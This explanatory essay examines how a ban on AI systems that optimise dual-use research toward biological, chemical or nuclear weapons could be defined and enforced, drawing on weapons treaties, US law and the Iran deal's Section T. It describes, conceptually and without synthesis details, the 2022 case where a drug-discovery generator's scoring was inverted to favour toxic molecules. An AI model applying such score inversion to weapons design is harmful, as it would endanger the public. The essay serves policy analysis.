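# Prohibiting AI systems that optimise dual-use research toward weapons: definitions and enforcement

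## What does it mean for an AI system to optimise research toward a weapon?

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results could also be used to cause serious harm. In the 1930s, German chemists looking for insecticides discovered the first nerve agents, and much of the physics behind a power reactor also applies to a nuclear bomb. To design a vaccine, a laboratory may study how a virus infects cells, and someone with harmful intentions could use what it learns.

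In recent years scientists have begun using AI systems that propose molecules, proteins or experiments and improve on them over many rounds. These systems search for medicines, vaccines and new materials. They could also search for weapons, and some scientists and campaign groups want governments to forbid that. One option is to ban AI systems that steer research toward results useful for weapons, especially biological, chemical and nuclear ones. Drafters of such a rule would first have to define steering, then decide which weapons the rule covers.

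### The optimisation loop

Optimisation means repeatedly proposing candidates, scoring them against an objective and using the scores to choose better ones. The objective is the quantity or instruction the system uses to rank candidates.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a harmless example of an AI system optimising research. They connected GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, to Ginkgo's "cloud laboratory" in Boston, where robots carry out experiments sent as software instructions. The task was to improve cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. The experimenter mixes DNA that encodes the protein with the working contents of broken-open cells, salts, buffers and energy sources. Because the ingredients interact, even specialists find it hard to predict which mixture will work best.

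*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' technical paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives the objective as the lowest cost per gram of one fluorescent test protein. Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The best earlier recipe cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams, or $698 per gram. A new recipe could therefore lower the cost per gram by using cheaper ingredients or by getting more protein out of the same ones.

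In each round, GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate holding 78 different mixtures in four copies, plus controls. A software check rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, left them to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed, which shows how much protein it contains. GPT-5 analysed the results, recorded its hypotheses in a laboratory notebook and designed the next batch. In the first round, the model had no experimental data. From the fourth round, it had internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the best earlier recipe.

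After six rounds in six months, the best mixture cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the earlier record, and yielded 27% more protein. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates for the six rounds, but Smith and colleagues give roughly those figures for the whole project and count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for GPT-5's six rounds. Some of the gain came from Ginkgo's staff, who improved the DNA template and the cell extract just before the fourth round, when the results jumped. People also prepared the ingredients and wrote the robots' protocols. The study optimised for a single protein, and all its authors work or have worked for the two companies, which also paid for it.

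Little in this project's set-up depends on the goal being cheap protein. If the scoring step used another measurable quantity, the same model and robots would search for something else. The software check covered volumes, plate layout, controls and available stock, but not the purpose of the experiments, which it had no reason to cover for this project. OpenAI acknowledged that such results "may have implications for biosecurity" and said that it assesses those risks separately under its company safety policy.

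The written objective also did not cover everything that improved. The cost of the added chemicals, excluding the DNA and the cell extract, fell from $60 to $26 per gram, although Smith and colleagues note that this "was not an explicit model objective". Here the side effect was welcome and easy to foresee, since the chemicals are part of the total cost. In other research, optimising one property could also change another that nobody asked for.

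A person looking for this project's objective would have needed to see the instruction, the laboratory measurement and the criteria from human experts. Besides the measured cost per gram, the team at times used another score to pick which of GPT-5's designs to run. In the first three rounds, a second language model acting as a senior scientist criticised the designs. The team dropped this kind of scoring for two rounds, and in the last round it graded GPT-5's reasoning against the experts' criteria, which rewarded thorough analysis and variety. The team could not establish that the second model's marks picked out better designs.

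### Design tools, research agents and automated laboratories

A biological design tool is an AI model trained mainly on biological data that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Chemists have similar tools for molecules. AlphaFold 2, the best known of the biological tools, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It does not optimise anything by itself, but it becomes part of an optimisation when somebody writes a program that proposes thousands of sequences, uses the model to evaluate each one and keeps the best. The objective in such a program is a scoring function, a few lines of code that give each candidate a number. A drug designer might add points for predicted binding to a target in the body and subtract points for predicted toxicity. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey by a pioneer of robot scientists, King (2026) observes that a predictive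 model generally works on a problem defined by people, with a measure of success that comes from outside the model. An inspector can read a scoring function, but it is also very easy to change. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company altered the scoring in their own software, and it began to propose toxic molecules.

A research agent is a general AI model that plans and carries out research steps with software tools or laboratory equipment. King's examples include Robin, which searches the literature, proposes experiments, interprets biological data and revises its hypotheses. Its objective is usually a written instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to find an existing drug that might help against a given disease. The model infers what makes one answer better than another from this instruction rather than from a formula, and different models may reach different interpretations.

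Agents also set their own goals as they work. During the protein project, GPT-5 noted that one class of ingredient accounted for much of the cost and suggested more than twenty others, many meant to replace or regenerate the expensive ones. The team bought those it could find on the market and added them to the list the model could use. Looking for substitutes was a sensible step toward GPT-5's assigned goal, and people decided whether to act on its suggestions, but nobody had told it to look for them and the original instruction didn't mention them.

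Developers can connect a design tool or an agent to an automated laboratory. Researchers call the combination a self-driving laboratory when the results of one set of experiments determine which experiments come next. Eve, a robot scientist for early drug discovery that King and colleagues described in 2015, worked this way, and the OpenAI and Ginkgo project connected an agent to a similar laboratory. In silico research, done wholly on computers, can only score a candidate by prediction, which may be wrong. Physical measurements in a laboratory test the prediction, and the results are used to correct the search. The choice of what to measure therefore becomes part of the objective, whatever the scoring function or the instruction contains.

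The more autonomously an AI system works, the less of its objective a person has set. King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 1, the system may optimise a function a person has specified. At level 3, it runs the whole loop, while people specify the objective, the available actions and the limits. At level 4, people give only high-level goals, resources and ethical limits, and the system formulates subsidiary questions itself. At level 5, it also identifies the important problems. King judges that the objectives and permitted actions of present systems are still largely predetermined, and that none has the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate scientist. If he is right, then somebody chose the objective of most systems in use today, and a law could hold that person responsible for it, though at level 4 that person would have chosen only part of the objective.

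An AI system can also help with a weapon without optimising anything. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes two dangers. AI could make it easier for a malicious person to get the knowledge and troubleshooting help needed for a dangerous biological agent, and it could increase the maximum possible harm by making it possible to design pathogens worse than those found in nature. A chatbot that answers questions about a known agent contributes to the first danger without running an optimisation loop. A search that improves its candidates round after round contributes most directly to the second. A ban on optimisation would therefore leave much ordinary misuse to other rules.

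As a working definition, an AI system optimises research toward a weapon when it runs such a loop, alone or with a laboratory, under an objective whose better-scoring results would materially help someone to make or improve a weapon. This does not settle whether the objective must be aimed at the weapon or whether it is enough that the results happen to lead there. Requiring that aim would exclude a project that drifts toward a weapon while its owners ignore the drift, but without the requirement the definition could cover vaccine research.

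### Which weapons

States may lawfully develop most weapons. Rules govern how armies use rifles, artillery, missiles and armed drones, but no general treaty forbids governments from designing better ones. Defence ministries pay for a great deal of research into improving these weapons, and some of that research uses AI.

Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest exception. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbid their members to develop such weapons. Both define a prohibited weapon largely by the purpose for which someone holds an agent, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion. Nuclear weapons are harder to place. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear arms together as "prohibited weapons" when it discusses the risks of civilian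 AI, which simplifies the nuclear case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 recognises five states as nuclear powers and obliges its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, from 2017, bans the weapons only for the states that have joined, and no nuclear-armed state has. The same computer search for a better warhead could therefore be a crime in one country and a government programme in another. A ban on AI systems can borrow its list of biological and chemical weapons from existing law, but for nuclear weapons it has to specify whose work it covers.

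Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, show how contested the boundary can be. In *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, the International Committee of the Red Cross calls on states to prohibit those that target people directly or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported in November that a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, after seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for the weaker text. Banning AI that helps to invent weapons is a different matter from banning weapons that use AI, but many of the same governments would have to agree to it.

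Defining "weapons-relevant" as "useful to an army" would be too broad in some respects and too narrow in another. Armies use antibiotics, batteries, weather forecasts and warm clothing, and military hospitals would benefit from cheaper proteins, so a rule with that scope would forbid much of applied science. It would also forbid states from using AI for work they may lawfully do without it, which military powers that resist limits on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept. However, the definition could exclude a disease that spreads beyond anyone's control. Such a disease is of little use to an army because it could infect its own troops, but it could still appeal to a terrorist group.

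### Where the idea of a ban comes from

The best-known early wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, hosted by FAR.AI's Safe AI Forum, included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes "red lines", things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do. Under "Assisting Weapon Development", it rules out systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or that breach the biological or chemical weapons convention.

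The sentence still needs most of its drafting. "Substantially" needs a baseline, such as a library, a search engine or last year's models, and the signatories do not give one. "Actors" includes governments with recognised nuclear arsenals as well as terrorists. The two conventions bind states, so a program cannot breach them as a government can. The test also depends on a system's effect, so it would cover a system that made weapon design much easier while pursuing a medical objective, but miss one that somebody had set to search for a weapon and that was not yet any good at it. The signatories knew the work was unfinished. They asked for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before the risk of crossing them became real, and they put the burden of proof on developers.

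The campaign text that followed is broader. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the call, which launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 and has more than 300 prominent signatories. It mentions engineered pandemics as a danger but names no specific ban. The weapons wording is in the campaign website's Q&A, where one example would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or violate the two conventions.

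"Facilitate" sets a lower threshold than "substantially increase", and a good chemistry tutor could meet it. "Deployment" narrows the rule again, but it is unclear whether a company or ministry that ran such a system only on its own premises would have deployed it. The organisers say they do not endorse any particular red line and that scientists and diplomats will have to supply the definitions.

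Expert groups have continued to discuss the subject since then. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among seven areas for red lines, but notes that participants had not reached full consensus on the specific proposals. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that scientists at a later IDAIS meeting, in London, called for stronger safeguards on the most advanced models and warned that biological misuse was "not far behind" the threat of AI-driven cyberattacks. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* calls for developers to assess new capabilities before releasing them. The organisers of the Global Call reported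 six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. Their July 2026 account of progress did not include a treaty or law that had adopted the weapons red line. Until governments write one, the most definite part of either red-line text is its reference to the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

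## Do existing weapons bans already cover design work done by AI?

The Biological Weapons Convention, whose text was agreed in 1971, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, agreed in 1992, do not mention AI, but a government that used AI to make a biological or chemical weapon would still violate them. It is less clear whether a government that only designed such a weapon would do so. The treaties bind only governments. Companies and individual researchers are subject to the national laws that implement the treaties, and those laws also have gaps.

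### How the general-purpose criterion works

The biological convention has 189 members, according to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons*. Under Article I, each member undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The article doesn't list forbidden germs. A vaccine maker can justify keeping a freezer of anthrax samples to test its vaccine, but it could hardly justify several tonnes. Even a small amount of an agent can be banned if no peaceful project has a use for that type.

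Article II of the chemical convention reaches a similar result in more steps. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". This covers many medicines and the chlorine that purifies drinking water. The article treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for "purposes not prohibited" and the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement, including riot control.

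The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check, but a chemical on no schedule can still be a weapon. The ban applies when someone makes a molecule to poison people, even if an AI program has only just invented it.

The criterion depends on both a person's intentions and the materials they hold, but an outsider can directly examine only the materials. *A Dangerous Loophole* (Raxter, 2021) points out that the phrase "no justification" in the biological convention lets a state offer some justification, however minor, for material it should not have. The chemical convention is tighter on this point because it requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with the permitted purpose.

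### Why the use of AI makes no difference

Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the use of AI "immaterial" to whether the conventions apply, because both concern purpose rather than particular agents or technologies. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) takes the same view of the biological convention and places AI-designed pathogens and automated laboratories within its scope.

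Lawyers have worked out the argument most fully for synthetic DNA, which companies now make to order from a sequence the customer sends as a computer file. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues argue in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* that the conventions cover weapons agents made with such DNA. Both treaties apply whatever the "origin or method of production" of an agent or chemical. The biological convention also requires its members to take new science into account when they review it. At their 2011 conference, the members declared that Article I covers every advance in biology and in any other science relevant to the treaty.

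Alexanian and colleagues add the general principle that international law applies to a new technology unless a treaty expressly excludes it. They cite the International Court of Justice, which advised in 1996 that the law on the use of force and the humanitarian law of war apply to every type of weapon, regardless of the technology behind it. All of this reasoning applies as well to AI as to synthetic DNA.

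However, it concerns how someone obtained an agent, and presupposes that the agent exists. It also leaves open how anyone would detect a violation, and the biological convention has no inspectors. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from an institute of the US National Defense University, describes a "profound mismatch" between what the treaties prohibit in principle and what they can govern in practice.

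The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the chemical convention, and its scientific advisers have begun to look at the design stage. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), warns that automated laboratories and remote access could change the traditional signs of weapons work. It recommends a list of indicators of AI misuse for national authorities. Some of the suggested indicators, such as unusual patterns of queries on chemical synthesis platforms, could appear before anyone had made anything. Such queries would be a reason to investigate, but they would not establish whether a government had broken the treaty.

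### Does a design on a computer count as "development"?

Neither convention defines "develop". This raises the question of whether a defence ministry is developing a weapon if it uses an AI system to search for a new toxin and saves the best hundred candidates, but orders nothing from a laboratory.

A lawyer who wanted to show a breach could point out that both treaties list "develop" before "produce" among the acts they forbid. "Develop" would add very little if it covered only agents that already existed. In ordinary speech, a company develops an aircraft for years before one flies, largely through drawings and simulations. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a treaty's terms to be read in their ordinary meaning and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The preamble to the biological convention expresses a determination to "exclude completely the possibility" of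 anyone using these agents as weapons, and a reading that let governments perfect their designs and wait to produce the weapons would fit badly with that purpose.

The chemical convention offers more grounds for arguing that design work is covered. It separately forbids "any military preparations to use chemical weapons" and assisting anyone "in any way" in a prohibited activity. A ministry that passed its hundred candidates to another country's weapons programme could break the rule on assistance without producing any chemical.

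The ministry's lawyer would answer that the treaties forbid the development of agents, toxins and chemicals, and that a file is none of these. A file has no quantity to compare with a peaceful need, and a molecular structure on a screen has no chemical action on life processes. The members of the biological convention have interpreted the term "agents" somewhat more broadly. UNODA's *Science and technology*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office, records their 2016 declaration that the treaty also covers the "components" of agents. A length of DNA could be such a component, but it is much harder to argue that the text file describing it is one. Alexanian and colleagues don't need to make that argument, because they want companies to screen orders and customers, which catches the design when someone tries to turn it into material.

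The drafting history also favours the ministry. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the final convention does not mention research. In 1991, the United Nations Security Council's Resolution 687 on Iraq's weapons named research facilities separately from development facilities. Governments have evidently mentioned research explicitly when they wanted a rule to cover it.

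One weakness in these arguments is that people regularly speak of developing something that does not exist yet, so the absence of a finished toxin cannot settle whether the ministry was developing one. Its files were probably part of the toxin's development if they belonged to a plan to make it, but "development" hardly describes them if nobody intended to make it. On this reading, a design is a breach when there is evidence of a plan, and the design alone will rarely provide that evidence.

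The files from design work may reveal little about its purpose. The OPCW's advisers recommended that its staff explore AI tools for mapping chemicals related to known warfare agents and anticipating new ways to make them, to prepare for future threats. This work would be lawful whatever "develop" means, because protection is a permitted purpose. A hostile government could run similar software and claim the same purpose.

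### What governments have done about paper designs

Governments came closest to publicly arguing the point in 2022, over a US patent. Russia had called a formal meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members to air its allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. One of its complaints concerned the patent, issued in 2015, for a drone that would release disease-carrying mosquitoes over enemy troops. The Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022) argued that US law allows a patent only for a complete description of an actual machine, and that a container for delivering biological agents therefore "has been developed".

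The United States replied that issuing a patent breaks neither convention, because a patent gives its owner no right to produce the invention, only a right to stop others from doing certain things with it (Quinn 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*). It added that several countries, including Russia, had issued similar patents, and that members could usefully discuss how to spot and handle such applications. This answer defended the patent office's decision but left open whether an inventor who draws a biological weapon has developed one.

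The other governments did not settle the question either. Lentzos reviewed their statements in *Biological weapon allegations* and found that only Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the convention. Eight states thought that the two still had questions to answer, 42 rejected the allegations, twelve took neither side and 25 were silent. The meeting ended without a result. Most of the argument was about laboratories, culture collections and funding, so the 42 rejections are poor evidence of what those governments think about designs. The case is also an unpromising precedent because only Russia pressed the broad reading of "developed", and it did so to support claims that hardly anyone believed, while it was invading Ukraine.

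In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, a paper for a student and early-career competition, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) propose adding "digital systems, computer code" to the weapons and equipment that the Biological Weapons Convention covers. They are mainly worried about hackers who might corrupt a DNA synthesiser or a factory's controls, but their wording would also cover software designed to "enable the production" of an agent for hostile purposes. This would remove the objection that the treaty does not ban programs. A general tool for designing proteins has no hostile purpose, though, and a prosecutor or a rival government would still have to prove one.

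### Section T of the Iran nuclear deal

Nuclear diplomacy provides a precedent for banning the computation itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons may not "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, a rule that does not mention development or design. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, filled part of that gap for Iran. In Section T of the deal's first annex, Iran undertook not to engage in four activities that could contribute to the development of a nuclear explosive device. The first was "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The others involved certain detonation systems, diagnostic instruments for explosive tests and a type of neutron source.

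Iran could ask a commission of the deal's parties to approve the detonation systems and the instruments for non-nuclear work, subject to monitoring. The entry on computer models had no such exception. Unlike the general-purpose criterion, it applied regardless of purpose, so Iran would have broken it by running a simulation out of scientific curiosity. It also had no expiry date, whereas many of the deal's limits on uranium enrichment did.

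Section T of the Iran nuclear deal also had no provision for checking compliance. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told Reuters that his tools for verifying it were limited. Other parts of the deal committed Iran to file declarations or give inspectors access, but he could find no such commitment in Section T. Russia held that verifying the section was not the agency's job. The United States said that it was, and its ambassador to the United Nations, Nikki Haley, argued that a promise nobody could inspect was empty. The agency's report that November listed Section T among the commitments it was verifying, but inspectors gained no new means of finding a program on a computer. Enriching uranium takes large plants and leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, while a simulation needs no such plant and leaves no particles.

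The IAEA already knew how hard it was to establish that a state had done weapons design work on computers. In December 2015, its final assessment of Iran's past activities concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It called the calculations incomplete and fragmented, and noted that some of the modelling could also apply to conventional explosives. Overall, it found that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, which had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. It found no credible signs of weapons-related activity after 2009. The IAEA's 2011 report had said that two member states supplied its information on modelling in 2008 and 2009. Inspectors had not found that evidence in a routine visit, and the IAEA reached its conclusion years after the work.

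The deal has since collapsed. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany brought back the United Nations sanctions that the deal had lifted, a step that Iran, Russia and China called invalid. In October, Iran declared that the deal's restrictions no longer applied.

Section T is still a useful drafting model. It shows that governments can agree to ban a class of computation outright when they can name what must not be simulated and the simulation has few civilian uses. Simulating a nuclear bomb meets both conditions fairly well, although the overlap with conventional explosives still caused trouble. Software that predicts whether a molecule is toxic meets neither, because every drug company needs it. The ban also applied to a single country, Iran, which accepted it in exchange for relief from heavy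 sanctions, so it is weak evidence of what the leading AI powers would accept for themselves.

### US criminal law and the Bond case

The conventions apply to individuals through national statutes, which Article IV of the biological convention requires. The two main US statutes show what a prosecutor could do about a design today.

Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", or to attempt or conspire to do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison. The statute excludes work for "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". Congress added "bona fide research" because the Biological Weapons Convention has no separate exception for research, but it did not define the phrase. A scientist with a grant, a protocol and a laboratory notebook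 would usually qualify. It is less clear how a court would treat a start-up that scored molecules for toxicity without recording why.

A second offence in the same section doesn't require a weapons purpose. It carries up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly possesses an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity "not reasonably justified" by research or another peaceful purpose. This is easier to prove, but it applies only to someone who has the agent, toxin or delivery system itself. A developer who has only a dangerous design therefore hasn't committed the possession offence, and can be convicted of the main offence only if prosecutors prove a weapons purpose. The law of attempt doesn't solve this, because it requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it. Saving a design file might not count as a substantial step, though ordering the materials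 might.

Section 229, the chemical weapons statute, follows the convention closely. It forbids anyone to knowingly develop, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, which it defines as a toxic chemical that its holder does not intend for a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes include peaceful activities such as research, without the qualifier "bona fide". Read literally, the statute covers anyone who uses a poisonous substance to hurt someone, and in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court considered whether the statute reached that far.

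Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on a close friend's car door, letterbox and doorknob at least 24 times after discovering that her husband had fathered a child with the friend. The friend's only injury was a minor burn on the thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, but all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to turn purely local crimes, which the states normally prosecute, into chemical weapons offences. He also relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", a term few people would use for what Bond had done. The other three justices thought that the statute plainly covered her conduct but that Congress had no power to apply it to her.

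The decision rests largely on the division of power between the federal government and the states, so it would not automatically protect an AI company with customers across the country. The chief justice's reliance on the ordinary meaning of words is more likely to matter. If Congress banned any AI system that produces "weapons-relevant" results, and a prosecutor used the ban against a university group with a toxicity model, a judge could well decide that the legislators had meant something narrower. But the judge would be setting a limit the drafters had left out, and only after the group had done the work.

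US law treats nuclear weapon designs more strictly. The Atomic Energy Act classes data on them as "Restricted Data" from the moment it is created, unless the government has declassified it, and punishes people who pass it on intending or expecting harm to the country. Whether this covers ideas that private citizens work out for themselves remains uncertain, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, before an appeals court ruled. US law has no similar category for biological or chemical weapon designs.

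### What a new ban would add

A company's drug-discovery system might keep returning extremely toxic candidates, and the staff might notice but leave the scoring unchanged and store the results on a server that half the firm can open. If the company has made nothing and does not want a weapon, neither of the two US weapons statutes applies. A ban on optimising research toward weapons could still require the company to review the objective before starting the search, record changes to the scoring, and stop or restrict the work if the results exceeded a specified threshold.

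Governments might not need a new treaty to regulate the use of AI to design biological weapons. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention already obliges them to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development of such weapons within their territory. Alexanian and colleagues cite that article, among others, to argue that governments should have DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. By the same reasoning, a government could regulate AI developers, as long as it respected the convention's protection of peaceful biology. A new treaty would mainly help by making the duties similar across countries.

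The larger change would be to impose liability without proof of a weapons plan. A legislature could punish a developer for recklessly running a dangerous search, or for failing to carry out a required review. The US possession offence is a partial model because it already depends on whether a peaceful purpose reasonably justifies what a person holds, and Congress could apply that test to a search as well as to a sample. But the present statutes distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory mostly by intention, and the two may run much the same software. If prosecutors no longer had to prove intention, the law would need to describe the forbidden research closely enough for a scientist to recognise it before starting.

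## Why is it hard to tell when research is heading toward a weapon?

Scientists can obey a ban only if they can recognise forbidden research in advance, and inspectors can enforce it only if they can distinguish that research from permitted research. In many projects the two look alike, because medical researchers and weapon designers may use the same software, the same data and sometimes the same objective. Any differences may appear only after months, or only to someone who can see the records of several organisations at once.

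### Predicting harm in order to avoid it

A drug company wants to find out early whether a promising molecule would poison patients, so it trains a model on molecules of known toxicity to predict how harmful a new one would be. The company's search program then lowers the score of any candidate that the model rates as dangerous. Someone who wanted a poison could use the same model and raise those scores instead.

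The following table shows four imaginary candidates with invented scores for benefit and hazard, each out of 10. The safety-minded objective is benefit minus hazard, and the harmful objective is hazard alone.

| Candidate | Predicted benefit | Predicted hazard | Safety-minded score | Safety-minded rank | Harmful score | Harmful rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
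| C | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 9 | −6 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Both searches use the same column of hazard predictions, but the first picks A and the second picks D. Banning the hazard model would make the medical search more dangerous, because the program would then score only benefit and pick B, which has the second-highest hazard of the four.

The medical company's files would also contain D and its hazard score of 9, because the program could not reject D without scoring it. So an inspector who found D on a server would learn little about the purpose of the search. The inspector would learn more from the later rounds, because the company's search would move on to variations of A and the other search to variations of D. After ten rounds the two sets of candidates should look quite different, but the inspector could see this only if somebody had kept the records and shared them.

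Some legitimate searches fall between these two. Suppose the program multiplies hazard by a weight, w, before subtracting it from benefit. The table uses a weight of 1. In general, A scores 8 − 2w and B scores 9 − 7w, so B scores higher when w is below 0.2. Many cancer drugs kill healthy cells along with the tumour, so a company developing them could have a sound medical reason to choose a weight of 0.1. Its program would then rank B above A while complying with a rule that hazard must always count against a candidate.

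In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that normally uses AI to look for medicines, reported that it had deliberately used its AI to design toxic molecules. Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, explains that the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to a conference on the security implications of new chemistry and biology. To prepare their talk, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues altered the company's molecule generator so that it favoured toxic compounds. According to Tech Brew (2022), it was producing deadly designs in under six hours. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in the podcast summary *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, put the number in the thousands and describe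 the molecules as at least as toxic as a well-known nerve agent. Those toxicities were software predictions, and the team synthesised none of the molecules.

Urbina found the experience "a little surreal" because it was so similar to the company's commercial work. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," he says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

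Von Csefalvay (2022) disputed the result's practical importance in a published reply, *A different shade of grey*, calling the prospect of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and remarking that the world already has enough of them. This is a fair objection to the more dramatic accounts. The software had produced a list of structures with predicted toxicities, not the "new biochemical weapons" described in the podcast summary. Somebody would still have to make a molecule, test the prediction and turn the molecule into something usable, and a person able to do all that might prefer an agent that chemists already understand. The objection has less bearing on how to define a ban, because the company's staff went from a permitted search to a harmful one with their usual tools, and the work looked to them like ordinary drug discovery, whether or not any of the molecules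 would have worked.

### Objectives that defence and attack share

An inspector who could read the scoring function in the toy example would see whether hazard raised or lowered a candidate's score. For some research, that would not show whether the purpose was defence or attack, because the defender and the attacker want the same thing from the program.

Vaccine design is a clear example. A vaccine trains the immune system to recognise a virus, but viruses such as influenza keep changing, and a changed virus may escape the immunity people have from vaccines or earlier infections. Vaccine designers want to predict these changes so they can update the vaccine before a new variant spreads, and they can use a program that scores possible variants by how well each would escape. The next vaccine should cover the highest-scoring variants, and an attacker would be most interested in the same ones.

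Vaccine designers and attackers both want an accurate ranking of viral variants with the most evasive at the top, so an attacker could use the same objective unchanged. The objective looks hostile on its own because it rewards variants that evade immunity. A ban on every search that rewards a harmful property would therefore stop this kind of forecasting, and an exception for vaccine designers would depend on what they said about their purpose.

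A group's later actions would be better evidence of its purpose. A vaccine group would use the ranking to choose what goes into the vaccine, while a weapons group would try to make the virus. But the vaccine group also has a reason to run experiments, because manufacturers hesitate to change a product based on an untested prediction. Laboratories can often check such predictions on harmless stand-ins, so a group that insisted on using the live virus would need to explain why. By then, though, the computer search would already have produced the ranking.

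Other biological design tools raise the problem in a milder form. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher, used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He says in SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer, and that the same ability could produce new toxins. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford and the Arc Institute announced in August that 16 AI-composed genomes had become working viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli*. An inspector would have a clue to the purpose of such virus design, because the project's files should show whether the designers chose to target bacteria or people. Escape forecasting lacks this clue because vaccine designers and attackers both target the human immune system.

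*Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research institute RAND, discusses how to prevent the misuse of AI in biology. In it, Guerra, the biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says she hopes for models that discover something like laws of nature in biology, which people could then use to find cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The more general the knowledge in such a model, the harder it is to separate a medical version from a dangerous one. A model that could predict in detail how proteins affect human cells would help people repair those cells or damage them.

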